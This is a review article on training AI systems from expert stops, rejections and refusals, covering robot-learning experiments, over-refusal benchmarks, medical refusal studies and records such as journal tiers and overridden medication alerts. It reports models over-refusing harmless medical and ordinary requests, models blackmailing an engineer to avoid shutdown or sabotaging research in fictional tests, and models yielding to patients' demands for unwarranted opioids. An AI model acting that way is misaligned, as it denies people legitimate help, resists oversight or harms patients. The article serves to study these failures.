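The simplest way to train a robot on demonstrations is to have it copy them. Its small errors then take it into situations the demonstrator never encountered, where it has nothing to copy and makes larger errors. DAgger, a 2011 method, addresses this by letting the robot act and asking an expert what they would have done in each situation it reaches. This tires the expert, so a variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert take over at will, and the robot copies only what the expert did while in control.

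Both methods assume that the expert's actions are worth copying. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment rather than to avoid getting so close. The paper's method, reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, gives a reward of −1 to the robot's last action before a takeover and 0 to every other action. The robot is then trained to minimise takeovers.

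The researchers compared the methods on three simulated tasks: a robot hand turning a pen, a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper. Other programs acted as the expert, and the researchers varied how well those programs could do the task themselves. A score of 100 is the reference for expert performance.

| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 90 | 88 | 73 | 78 |
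| Pen | about 40 | 81 | 60 | 36 |
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker | about 110 | 109 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker | about 70 | 100 | 45 | 20 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper | about 110 | 109 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper | about 40 | 108 | 41 | 39 |
| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 25 | 20 |

With the weakest experts, HG-DAgger did worse than plain copying of demonstrations, which scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks. Copying was competitive when the expert was very good and in control most of the time. A version of HG-DAgger in which the best walker expert controlled 85% of the steps, at random moments, scored 113.

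The apparently strong support for learning from rejections in the RLIF column depends on how the simulated expert decided when to step in. A separate judge estimated how good each action was. The expert stepped in 95% of the time when the judge rated the expert's action sufficiently above the robot's, and 5% of the time otherwise. In the main walker tests, the judge came from an expert that scored 110 points, even when the program taking the controls scored 20. Under the copying methods, the expert stepped in either at random or when its own action differed enough from the robot's, so those methods did not benefit from the better judge.

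When Luo and colleagues gave the 20-point walker expert a worse judge, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 with a 60-point judge and to 34 with a 10-point one. Their theory leads to the same conclusion. Let *L*(judge) and *L*(expert) be how far the judge's and the expert's own behaviour fall short of the best possible. Under the paper's assumptions, the shortfalls of the trained robots are at most

RLIF: min(*L*(judge), *L*(expert)) + *c*

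DAgger: *L*(expert) + *c*

where *c* is larger when the expert tolerates worse actions before stepping in. These are upper limits, so they don't guarantee that RLIF will win in a particular case. If the expert judges no better than they perform, the two limits are the same. Penalising the stop has an advantage when people can recognise bad work better than they can do good work, which is the situation that makes expert rejections attractive in the first place. The experiment built that situation in and did not test whether real experts are in it.

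RLIF also doesn't learn from stops alone. In the simulated tasks it started with 10 to 50 demonstrations, and its training data included whatever the expert did after taking over. When takeovers came at random moments, its average score on the pen task fell from 78 to 35, so the timing carried information. But with the best experts, random takeovers still gave scores of 107 on the walker task and 94 on the hopper task, presumably because the data contained so much good behaviour.

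A human operator supplied the interventions in two further tests on a real robot arm. After five imperfect demonstrations and six rounds of practice, which took 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 trials. In the other test, it unfolded a cloth in 19 of 20 trials after seven rounds. People can evidently time their interventions well enough for the method to work on short tasks where failure is easy to see.

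In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a person followed a real robot along pavements and switched off its autonomy whenever it did something undesirable. The robot learned to predict which actions would lead to a switch-off and planned its route to avoid them. It coped with parked bicycles, dense foliage and sun glare, and outperformed an imitation-learning system and a reinforcement-learning system. This kind of feedback suits obstacle avoidance because almost all the robot needs to learn is what to keep away from.

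The takeover itself is more useful for tasks that need a precise movement. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) observes that people tend to step in when a robot arm is struggling to get into a difficult position and give back control once it is through. Their interventions show where the difficulty is and how to get past it, and the method learns from both. HIL-SERL, a later system that *UniIntervene++* describes, also keeps people's corrections as demonstrations while training the robot by reinforcement learning.

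### When the expert does nothing

A supervisor's decision not to take over is also feedback. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) interprets it as a judgment that the system's behavior was "good enough", even if the expert might have acted differently. The method sorts each run into three kinds of data and trains a function that assigns every action a penalty.

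- Actions well before a takeover were good enough, so their cost should be below a fixed threshold.
- Actions just before a takeover were bad, so their cost should be above it. In these experiments that meant the last 15 steps, or about three metres of driving.
- The expert's own actions should cost less than the alternatives in the same situation.

The first two rules draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, which preference pairs do not. Spencer and colleagues proved that these two rules can be enough for a robot to learn to stay within the acceptable region from stops alone, given a suitable cost function and enough rounds of practice. They also proved that a robot trained only on the expert's recoveries may recover perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require recovery.

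One experiment used a human expert and a one-tenth-scale model car that had to make a sharp right turn without hitting anything.

| Method | Expert samples needed | Total samples needed | Jerkiness of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying full demonstrations | over 1,680 (never succeeded) | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Copying recoveries only (HG-DAgger) | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Recoveries, stops and non-intervention | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
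| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

The car learned to avoid collisions fastest by copying recoveries, so the extra information did not reduce the expert's work here, although it did in simulation. The extra information did improve the driving. People steer sharply when they rescue a car, and a car that had learned only from rescues weaved along the corridor. The stretches in which the expert did nothing provided examples of ordinary driving. A log of a lawyer's redlines could be unbalanced in the same way if it left out the clauses that the lawyer had read and left unchanged.

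How readily the expert steps in also affects what the system learns. In simulation, an expert who took over at the slightest error kept the car out of the situations it most needed to learn about, while a very tolerant expert taught it very little. In another test, which used a racing game, the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. The car learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

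Silence can be read as approval only if someone was watching and would have acted. The coding plugin that RLinf described makes the opposite assumption, and silence is at least as hard to interpret in clinical systems.

### Stops compared with other kinds of feedback

Luo and colleagues compared stopping with copying when the expert often performed poorly. Two 2026 papers instead simulate teachers who know the true reward, and stops perform much worse in both.

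The machine-teaching study by Larian and colleagues also measured how quickly each kind of feedback narrows the possible reward functions. A single demonstration left only a small fraction of them, because it showed that the chosen action at each step was at least as good as every alternative. It took 15 to 20 comparisons to narrow them nearly as far. Stops narrowed them slowly and then levelled off, since further stops on similar paths mostly repeated what the learner already had. The teaching algorithm, which picks mazes that complement each other, needed an average of 12 lava mazes with stops and 5.5 with demonstrations. In one set of 50 lava mazes, robots taught by stops fell short of the best possible reward by an average of 0.188, while those taught by any of the other three methods reached it.

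Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, present a method that learns one reward function from preference pairs, demonstrations, ratings and stops together. It treats each kind of feedback as evidence about the same hidden reward, much as Jeon and colleagues proposed, and needs a formula for how likely a person with a given reward would be to give that feedback. For stops, the formula says that mistakes build up until the supervisor intervenes. If Δ is how much worse an action was than the best one available, the chance of a stop at step *τ*, given that none has happened yet, is

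1 − e^(−λ × (Δ_*τ* + ρΔ_(*τ*−1) + ρ²Δ_(*τ*−2) + …))

The constant λ sets how strict the supervisor is, and ρ sets how slowly the effect of earlier mistakes fades. The simulated supervisors had ρ = 0.1. With λ = 1, a single mistake of size 2 would have an 86% chance of causing a stop immediately, 18% one step later and 2% the step after that.

Baur and colleagues ran two tests. In the main test, they set a separate amount for each kind of feedback, which for the three grid mazes was 64 pairs, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration. In the other, they gave every combination of feedback kinds the same total, 64 items for the mazes and 256 for a simulated moon landing. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the performance of an agent trained on the true reward.

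| Task and test | Pairs | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | Demonstrations and stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff maze, main | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Cliff maze, equal total | 59.0 | 45.4 | 61.6 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| Sparse maze, main | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Sparse maze, equal total | 70.0 | 60.7 | 64.7 | 15.0 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
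| Trap maze, main | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 84.9 | 95.3 |
| Trap maze, equal total | 74.5 | 45.0 | 59.2 | 41.7 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Moon landing, main | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 104.5 | 93.5 |
| Moon landing, equal total | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 90.1 | 112.4 |

In the main test, adding 256 stops to one demonstration raised the score in every maze. When the total amount of feedback was equal, stops were the weakest single kind in all three mazes, and replacing some demonstrations with stops never helped. Stops seem useful as an addition when someone is already supervising, but a poor substitute for demonstrations. The exact figures are unreliable, since in the cliff maze the larger set of demonstrations scored lower than a single one. Two other tasks are uninformative because almost every kind of feedback scored close to 100 when the totals were equal.

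Combining all four kinds also made the method less sensitive to bad data, except for misleading demonstrations. The combined method kept at least 90% of its score in the mazes when the researchers made the stops, pairs or ratings misleading, but only 38% in the cliff maze and 50% in the sparse one when they made the demonstrations misleading.

These results are compatible with RLIF's. The simulated teachers in both 2026 papers gave optimal or nearly optimal demonstrations, whereas the experts in RLIF's most favourable tests were bad at the task but had excellent judges deciding when to stop the system. RLIF also kept collecting stops on the robot's latest mistakes, over as many as 100 rounds of practice, while the method of Baur and colleagues learned from a fixed set. If the hospital's lawyer drafts clauses as well as they review them, a few clauses written by the lawyer should teach the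 system more than the same number of stops. Stops become more valuable if the lawyer is much better at spotting a bad clause than at writing a good one. None of these experiments measured the gap between real experts' skill at judging work and their skill at doing it.

### Mistakes that show late

A stop is easy to learn from when it comes straight after the mistake. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person with no skill at the games could prevent at the last moment. They left out losing a point in Pong because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Spencer and colleagues could assume that the fault lay in the last three metres of driving before the stop.

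Reinforcement learning can pass a penalty back to earlier actions, but the effect fades. Luo and colleagues used a setting that reduces a penalty's weight by 1% for each step of delay, so less than 1% of the weight is left after 500 steps. The robot also has to repeat the task many times to learn which earlier actions mattered. A peg that misses its hole does no harm, and the arm can try again a few seconds later.

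The hospital may discover that a liability cap is too low only when patient data leaks, two years after the lawyer approved the contract. Until then, the log contains no intervention, and a method that treats the lack of a stop as approval would have learned that the clause was good enough. By the time the complaint arrives, hundreds of other drafts will have followed the faulty one, and nobody can rerun the negotiation to see whether the other side would have accepted a higher cap. Learning from stops would transfer better to faults that the lawyer can see as they happen, such as an AI agent about to send the other side a confidential document.

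## Tests of learned refusals on cases the model has not seen

A stop button only helps while someone is watching, so developers also train models to refuse some requests on their own, using a limited set of examples. A model may learn from these which requests an expert would refuse, or it may learn only what the refused examples looked like. If it learns only what they looked like, it may refuse a harmless request that resembles them or comply with a harmful one that doesn't.

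### How models learn to refuse

Developers train refusals in much the same way as other behaviour. They collect harmful requests, fine-tune the model on replies that decline them, and use preference pairs or reinforcement learning to make these replies more likely. Training on preference pairs can have the opposite effect, as when likelihood displacement made two models refuse less often. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would tend to refuse everything. Many companies add classifiers that block a request before the model answers or check the answer afterwards. A blocked request looks much the same to the user as a refusal written by the model.

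*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes a common side effect of strengthening this training: a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more of the harmless requests that resemble them. One example is "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program.

Something similar could happen with the hospital's lawyer. Suppose the lawyer has taught an AI system which drafting requests to refuse, and two new ones arrive:

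- "We're selling our old scanner. Write a clause that hides its known fault from the buyer."
- "We're buying a scanner. Write a clause that stops the seller hiding a known fault from us."

The lawyer would refuse the first request, because the clause would deceive the buyer, and draft the second. But if every refused request in the training data mentioned hiding a fault and no accepted request did, the rules "refuse requests that mention hiding a fault" and "refuse requests that would deceive the other side" would fit the data equally well. A system that learned the first rule would wrongly refuse the second request. It would also write the false statement "the seller knows of no faults" for a user whose attached email describes one, because that request never mentions hiding anything.

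### Harmless requests that look harmful

Researchers measure over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. XSTest, from 2023, matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. OR-Bench, from 2024, is a larger collection of harmless requests that seem harmful.

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models, most of them now old. On OR-Bench, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave harmful answers to 0.3% of toxic ones. Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, at 0.8% and 0.2%, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the two error rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03), so a high refusal rate was no evidence that a model refused the right things. Some refusals seemed to depend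 on a single word. For example, Llama-3-8B declined to respond to someone who wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

More recent models hardly ever fail XSTest. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested six models on ten public collections of prompts in August 2026 and counted a reply as a refusal if two AI judges agreed it was one. The table gives the percentage of requests refused. The first three collections contain harmless requests, so lower is better. HarmBench contains harmful ones.

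| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Opus 5, including blocked requests | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |

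The last row adds the requests that Anthropic's classifier stopped. The classifier accounts for about three quarters of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, and including it brings Opus 5 close to Gemini 3.1 Pro on all the tests. The three models that wrote the most refusals to harmful requests also wrote the most to harmless ones on the two harder tests. These systems seem to differ more in how cautious they are than in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas found no such pattern, but they counted harmful answers rather than refusals, and a reply can be harmless without being a refusal.

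Another of Jordan's results suggests that the models respond to more than topics and alarming words. In 265 cases, a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote these as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the model answered every time in 263 of the cases. Whether a request asks for instructions or an explanation is much closer to a real ground for refusal than the word "kill" is, but it is still only a cue, since most instructions are harmless.

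### Refusals of ordinary medical questions

These collections consist of requests chosen because they were likely to cause trouble. Most models rarely refuse ordinary professional questions. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused 10 of 610 mental-health conversations, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written in a clinician's voice. Models can also refuse too little. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models medical questions with false evidence, and an AI judge found no refusals among 1,600 sampled answers, even though some of the questions were potentially hazardous.

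Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was an exception. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that it refused 17.4% of MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also refused 99.4% of RareBench, which asks for possible diagnoses of a rare disease from a list of symptoms. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of either set. The refused questions weren't unusually hard. Fable 5 missed 258 MedQA questions, including the 222 it refused, and the other three models all answered 215 of those correctly.

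The researchers looked for what set off the refusals. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the preclinical part of the exam, which covers basic science, compared with 45.1% of the questions that Fable 5 answered. On RareBench, 90.7% of the refusals remained after the researchers removed the statement that the model was assisting a specialist physician. Without it, Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, but 48.8% from another, in which the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases of adults. (The paper attributes these two rates to the original wording, but the rates for all the collections together match the total for the new wording.) Neither pattern explained every decision, since Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases from the same collection and refused the other.

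Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether the model or a classifier had refused the questions. The RareBench refusals came back empty, before the model had written anything, which suggests a classifier. Anthropic had described its biology classifier as a guard against misuse such as designing pathogens. If that classifier blocked these routine diagnostic questions, it was reacting to something they share with dangerous biology rather than to any actual danger.

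In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but warned that the classifiers would still block some harmless uses. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), biomedical research organisations can apply for access to Mythos, the same model without Fable's strong biology safeguards. Vetting adds information about who is asking and why, which no classifier can reliably get from the request.

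### Teaching refusals with reasons

The most detailed evidence on whether learned refusals carry over to new situations concerns an AI agent's own conduct. In fictional tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training meant to prevent such behaviour. Its main test averaged results from three scenarios, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

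The researchers first trained on cases similar to the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent did not use the unethical option. For a second version, they gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the responses, such as to oppose deception and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instructions before training. The agent behaved correctly in both versions but reasoned more about its ethical obligations in the second.

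In another dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user had a reasonable goal but could achieve it by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and Claude gave advice. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on the main test after each kind of training. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
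| Correct behaviour in cases like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice worked only when it was good. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

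Models that rarely misbehaved on the main test could still misbehave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues also used a broader automated audit, and training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. The model trained on advice had the best overall result in an older version of the audit. Anthropic had also trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on cases like the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

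In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The stories did not depict blackmail or the other test scenarios, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Their narration could include a character's reasons as well as its actions. Training on a large set of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on the documents also improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

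OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. One of its models scored about the same on realistic tests whether it was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs or badly behaved ones. The companies used different documents and models, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that training on such documents is not a reliable remedy.

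In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Anthropic researcher Lindsey wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He added that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment, not a new experiment, but it matches the results for the cases like the test. The advice data looks like a promising exception.

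The fall from 22% to only 15% should concern a developer with a log of unexplained rejections, because thousands of correct examples taught the model little, even about nearly identical cases. The result also does not support the hope that enough prohibitions will converge on acceptable behaviour, at least when they all come from similar situations. A developer should therefore test the system on kinds of work missing from the log, since it may score well on familiar cases and still fail on unfamiliar ones.

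The experiments do not show that unexplained rejections by experts are useless. The training data consisted of demonstrations of good conduct, not verdicts on finished work. Claude wrote both the responses and the reasons, and no lawyer or physician rejected anything. Even the plainer transcripts contained some ethical reasoning, so the experiments compared smaller and larger amounts of it. The reasons also concerned deception and oversight, topics that are common in pretraining data. A lawyer's reason for rejecting a clause may depend on facts about one hospital that the model has never seen. That could make stating the reason more valuable, or leave the model less able to apply it elsewhere.

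### When professionals think a model should hold back

Professionals have more options than carrying out a request or refusing it. They can also ask for more information or pass the case to a colleague. Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenMTB-Audit*, tested these distinctions with 500 invented lung-cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. The correct label depended on the evidence for the treatment:

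- *supported*, if the evidence favoured it and nothing important was missing;
- *partially supported*, if it had a sound rationale but an oncologist needed to review it, for example because the patient was very frail;
- *unsupported*, if it did not suit the tumour's mutation or the type of cancer;
- *insufficient information*, if the record lacked something essential.

Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases, more than half of them chosen because AI systems had disagreed about them. The first oncologist agreed with the benchmark on all 50 and the second on 34. Cohen's kappa between the two oncologists was 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The table shows the second oncologist's agreement with the first next to the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on all 500 cases. GPT-4o worked from a checklist that included the four labels.

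| Correct label | Second oncologist agreed | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 19 of 20 | 98% |
| Partially supported | 8 of 10 | 0% |
| Supported | 6 of 10 | 75% |
| Insufficient information | 1 of 10 | 58% |

The two oncologists agreed almost completely about which treatments to reject, but hardly at all about when the record had too little information to judge. In seven cases, the first followed the written definition and wanted details of the patient's general condition and earlier treatment, while the second thought the molecular evidence was enough. Systems trained on each oncologist's rejections would therefore learn much the same standard for unsuitable treatments, but different standards for missing information.

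GPT-4o approved about 3 of the 180 unsupported treatments. Of the 60 partially supported ones, it approved 31 without the necessary caution and wrongly rejected the other 29. Ashrafi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and its smaller version, so newer models may do better.

Peng, Wang and colleagues' *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested only requests that should be refused. In it, 19 models played emergency doctors whose patients demanded a brain scan, antibiotics or opioids that guidelines advise against. Each model had the relevant guideline in its instructions, and a simulated patient pressed it for ten exchanges. Two models never gave in and one always did. Overall, the models agreed to 44.0% of the requests for scans, 37.9% for antibiotics and 27.2% for opioids. Three AI judges classified the conversations, and two physicians checked 95 of them. The judges and physicians agreed almost perfectly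 on whether a model had given in, with a kappa of 0.96.

Many of these models evidently failed to apply a rule they had learned. But none of the patients needed what they asked for, so a model that politely refused every request and explained why would have scored perfectly. The study therefore can't show how many patients such a model would wrongly deny a scan.

Deferring is harder to judge because the right moment depends on what the expert expects to learn next. In *DoC* (2026), a clinician with emergency medical training read 60 emergency conversations in stages and chose at each stage to give a diagnosis or wait. The clinician's first diagnosis was right in 68.3% of cases. A model trained to make the same choice waited slightly longer and was right in 75.0%. With the whole conversation available, the clinician was right in 90.0% of cases and the model in 80.0%. A model that copied this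 clinician's timing would therefore learn to give a diagnosis too early in some cases.

A clinician in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) reviewed 16 replies to patients asking how urgently they needed care. Four replies made their advice depend on how the symptoms developed, and the clinician approved of this in three. In another case, the clinician thought the model should have waited because only time would reveal the diagnosis, even though the model's answer matched the official one. With one reviewer and so few cases, these verdicts can't give reliable error rates.

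Experts may also decline to judge because they do not know enough. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) allowed physicians to abstain from marking an answer, which they did more often on harder questions. The two AI graders whose marks were closest to the physicians' never abstained. A system can thus imitate experts' judgments well without learning when they would abstain.

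All these studies are medical, and none provides comparable figures for lawyers. None trained a model on professionals' refusals and then tested it on a new kind of case. The closest test was of a rule-based system that Ashrafi and colleagues built for their cancer cases. They refined the system after seeing the oncologists' labels, so its agreement with those labels is not an independent test. However, they also removed five tumour profiles from its knowledge base and tested it on the 165 cases that involved them. It still caught every unsafe recommendation, but its accuracy fell to 47.9% because it classed many well-supported treatments as lacking information.

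## Records of real decisions: journals, clinics and code review

Editors, physicians and software maintainers make far more judgements in their ordinary work than any researcher could pay for, and much of this work leaves a record. Unlike most of the labels in the experiments so far, these records come from decisions with real consequences. But the experts were trying to fill a journal, treat a patient or keep a program working, not to teach a model, and their records often leave out the reasons.

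### Learning where papers were published

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models on where researchers in eight social sciences had published their work. They reduced each article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods, results, authors and journal. Experts sorted the journals in each field into four tiers (exceptional, strong, fair and limited), and each pitch received the tier of its journal. Gong, Li and Zhou then fine-tuned models to predict each pitch's tier. In management, they used 4,479 pitches for training and 120 others for testing, 30 from each tier.

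The researchers also gave the 120 test pitches to 48 journal editors and editorial board members, 174 junior researchers, and 11 general-purpose AI models.

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Chance | 25% |
| General-purpose AI models, average | 31.1% |
| Individual experts, average | 36.2% |
| Best general-purpose model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 38.8% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
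| Best fine-tuned model (Qwen3-4B) | 59.2% |

In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology). Fine-tuning made the largest difference for weak pitches. Across all eight fields, the best fine-tuned models recognised 69% of the pitches from the lowest tier, compared with 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Six of the 11 general-purpose models never put a management pitch in that tier, so they would be useless for predicting rejections.

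The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks. Each expert rated only eight pitches, and each pitch received 3.2 ratings on average, so two people could form a majority. The researchers dropped 31 pitches with tied votes, so the experts' 41.6% is 37 correct answers out of 89, whereas the model answered all 120. Larger panels might not have helped much, though. The junior researchers gave about 21 ratings per pitch, and their majority vote was right 40.8% of the time, compared with 36.1% in simulated panels as small as the experts'.

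The experts also had a different task from the model. The model had learned to predict journal tiers from thousands of examples, while the survey asked the experts to rate the quality of an idea. Their answer still counted as wrong if it didn't match the journal's tier. An editor could correctly judge an idea to be ordinary and be marked wrong because the paper had got into a top journal thanks to excellent data that the pitch left out.

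The experts hardly agreed. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.047, barely above chance. Gong and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 48 earlier studies of journal reviewers that found 0.17. On a measure that gives credit for near agreement, the experts reached 0.307, so they shared some sense of which ideas were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places. An AI system trained on one editor's rejections could therefore learn a cutoff that other editors would not accept.

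Gong and colleagues argue that the publication record is more consistent than individual reviewers because it combines thousands of their decisions. They regard it as a store of collective tacit knowledge, in Collins's sense. They also used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in writing before choosing a tier. It scored 40.3%, compared with 55.0% to 59.2% for the four directly fine-tuned models, which they take as further evidence that this knowledge is hard to put into words. They tested only one reinforcement-learning setup in one field, and a better setup might close the gap.

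### Selection without rejection

These data include only published papers and don't record whether other journals rejected them first. A paper in the third tier may have gone there after five better journals rejected it, or its authors may have chosen that journal first because it reaches the right readers. The data therefore resemble a large set of graded demonstrations, and they don't show the quality below which no journal would publish a paper.

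The models also learn to predict a journal's tier, which is not the same as quality. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that the models may inherit a bias against novel work. The models could also be relying on topics and phrases that are common in certain journals. Gong and colleagues think this unlikely because models without fine-tuning scored close to chance, but fine-tuning could itself teach a model which topics and phrases go with which tier. When the researchers shortened the management pitches to brief statements, GPT-4.1's score fell from 55.0% to 49.2%, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano's fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The smaller model had evidently relied heavily on details of the longer text.

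Most of what the models learned did not carry over to other fields. GPT-4.1, trained on management, averaged 37.9% in the other seven fields, so it kept about 13 of its 30 percentage points above chance. Qwen3-4B kept about 7 of its 34 points. Standards also change over time. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on new papers, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, which the researchers attribute to rising standards.

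Gong and colleagues recommend retraining the models regularly and using them to sort submissions, not to replace reviewers. The most confident tenth of predictions were right 94.6% of the time on average, so a journal could act on those and send the rest to people. However, if the journal rejected papers based on these predictions, no reviewer would read them, and later training data would partly record the model's own decisions.

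### Citations as a substitute for verdicts

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used citations instead of journal tiers. The training data was 720,341 pairs of papers, each from the same field and period, and reinforcement learning trained a model to pick the paper with more citations. In testing, an answer counted as correct only if the model picked the same paper regardless of the order in which the two were shown. The accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A version trained only on computer science papers improved by 3 to 7 points in mathematics, physics and other fields, compared with 10 to 17 points for the version trained on all fields.

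The citation-trained model could also predict which of two submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, had the higher review scores. It was right 88.5% of the time, up from 76.8% before training. This test is closer to predicting rejections than the journal study was, because the reviewers were scoring submissions. But the model still only compared two papers, which doesn't show whether either was good enough to accept.

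Tong and colleagues also used a smaller citation-trained model as a reward model to train a system that proposes research ideas. Three AI judges preferred the trained system's idea to the original system's for 81.5% of test papers. With a reward model that had no citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on citations. Nobody carried out the proposed research to test whether the ideas were good.

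Gong and colleagues object that citations build up over years, depend on a journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and are not available when a reviewer decides. Tong and colleagues reduced some of these problems by comparing papers linked to the same faculty member, and their models still improved. They accept that some influential papers attract few citations at first. A paper may also have few citations because hardly anyone read it, which does not reflect expert judgement.

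### Overridden medication alerts

Hospitals have a more direct record of experts saying no. Prescribing software warns physicians about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and logs whether they override each warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which physicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The table gives the lowest and highest results for each type of alert.

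| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4–100% |
| Dose | 43.9–88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27–87.5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 0–95% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14.3–57% |

These reviewers usually worked from written criteria and agreed with each other far more than the journal editors did, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. Each study had its own criteria, which may explain some of the variation.

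An override log can therefore contain mostly mistakes. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, prescribers overrode 78.2% of alerts about kidney function, and reviewers judged only 85 of 289 sampled overrides (29.4%) appropriate. A model that predicted those overrides perfectly would be repeating a bad decision about seven times in ten. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of drug-interaction alerts in primary care, 68.2% of sampled overrides were appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 providers who overrode alerts most often.

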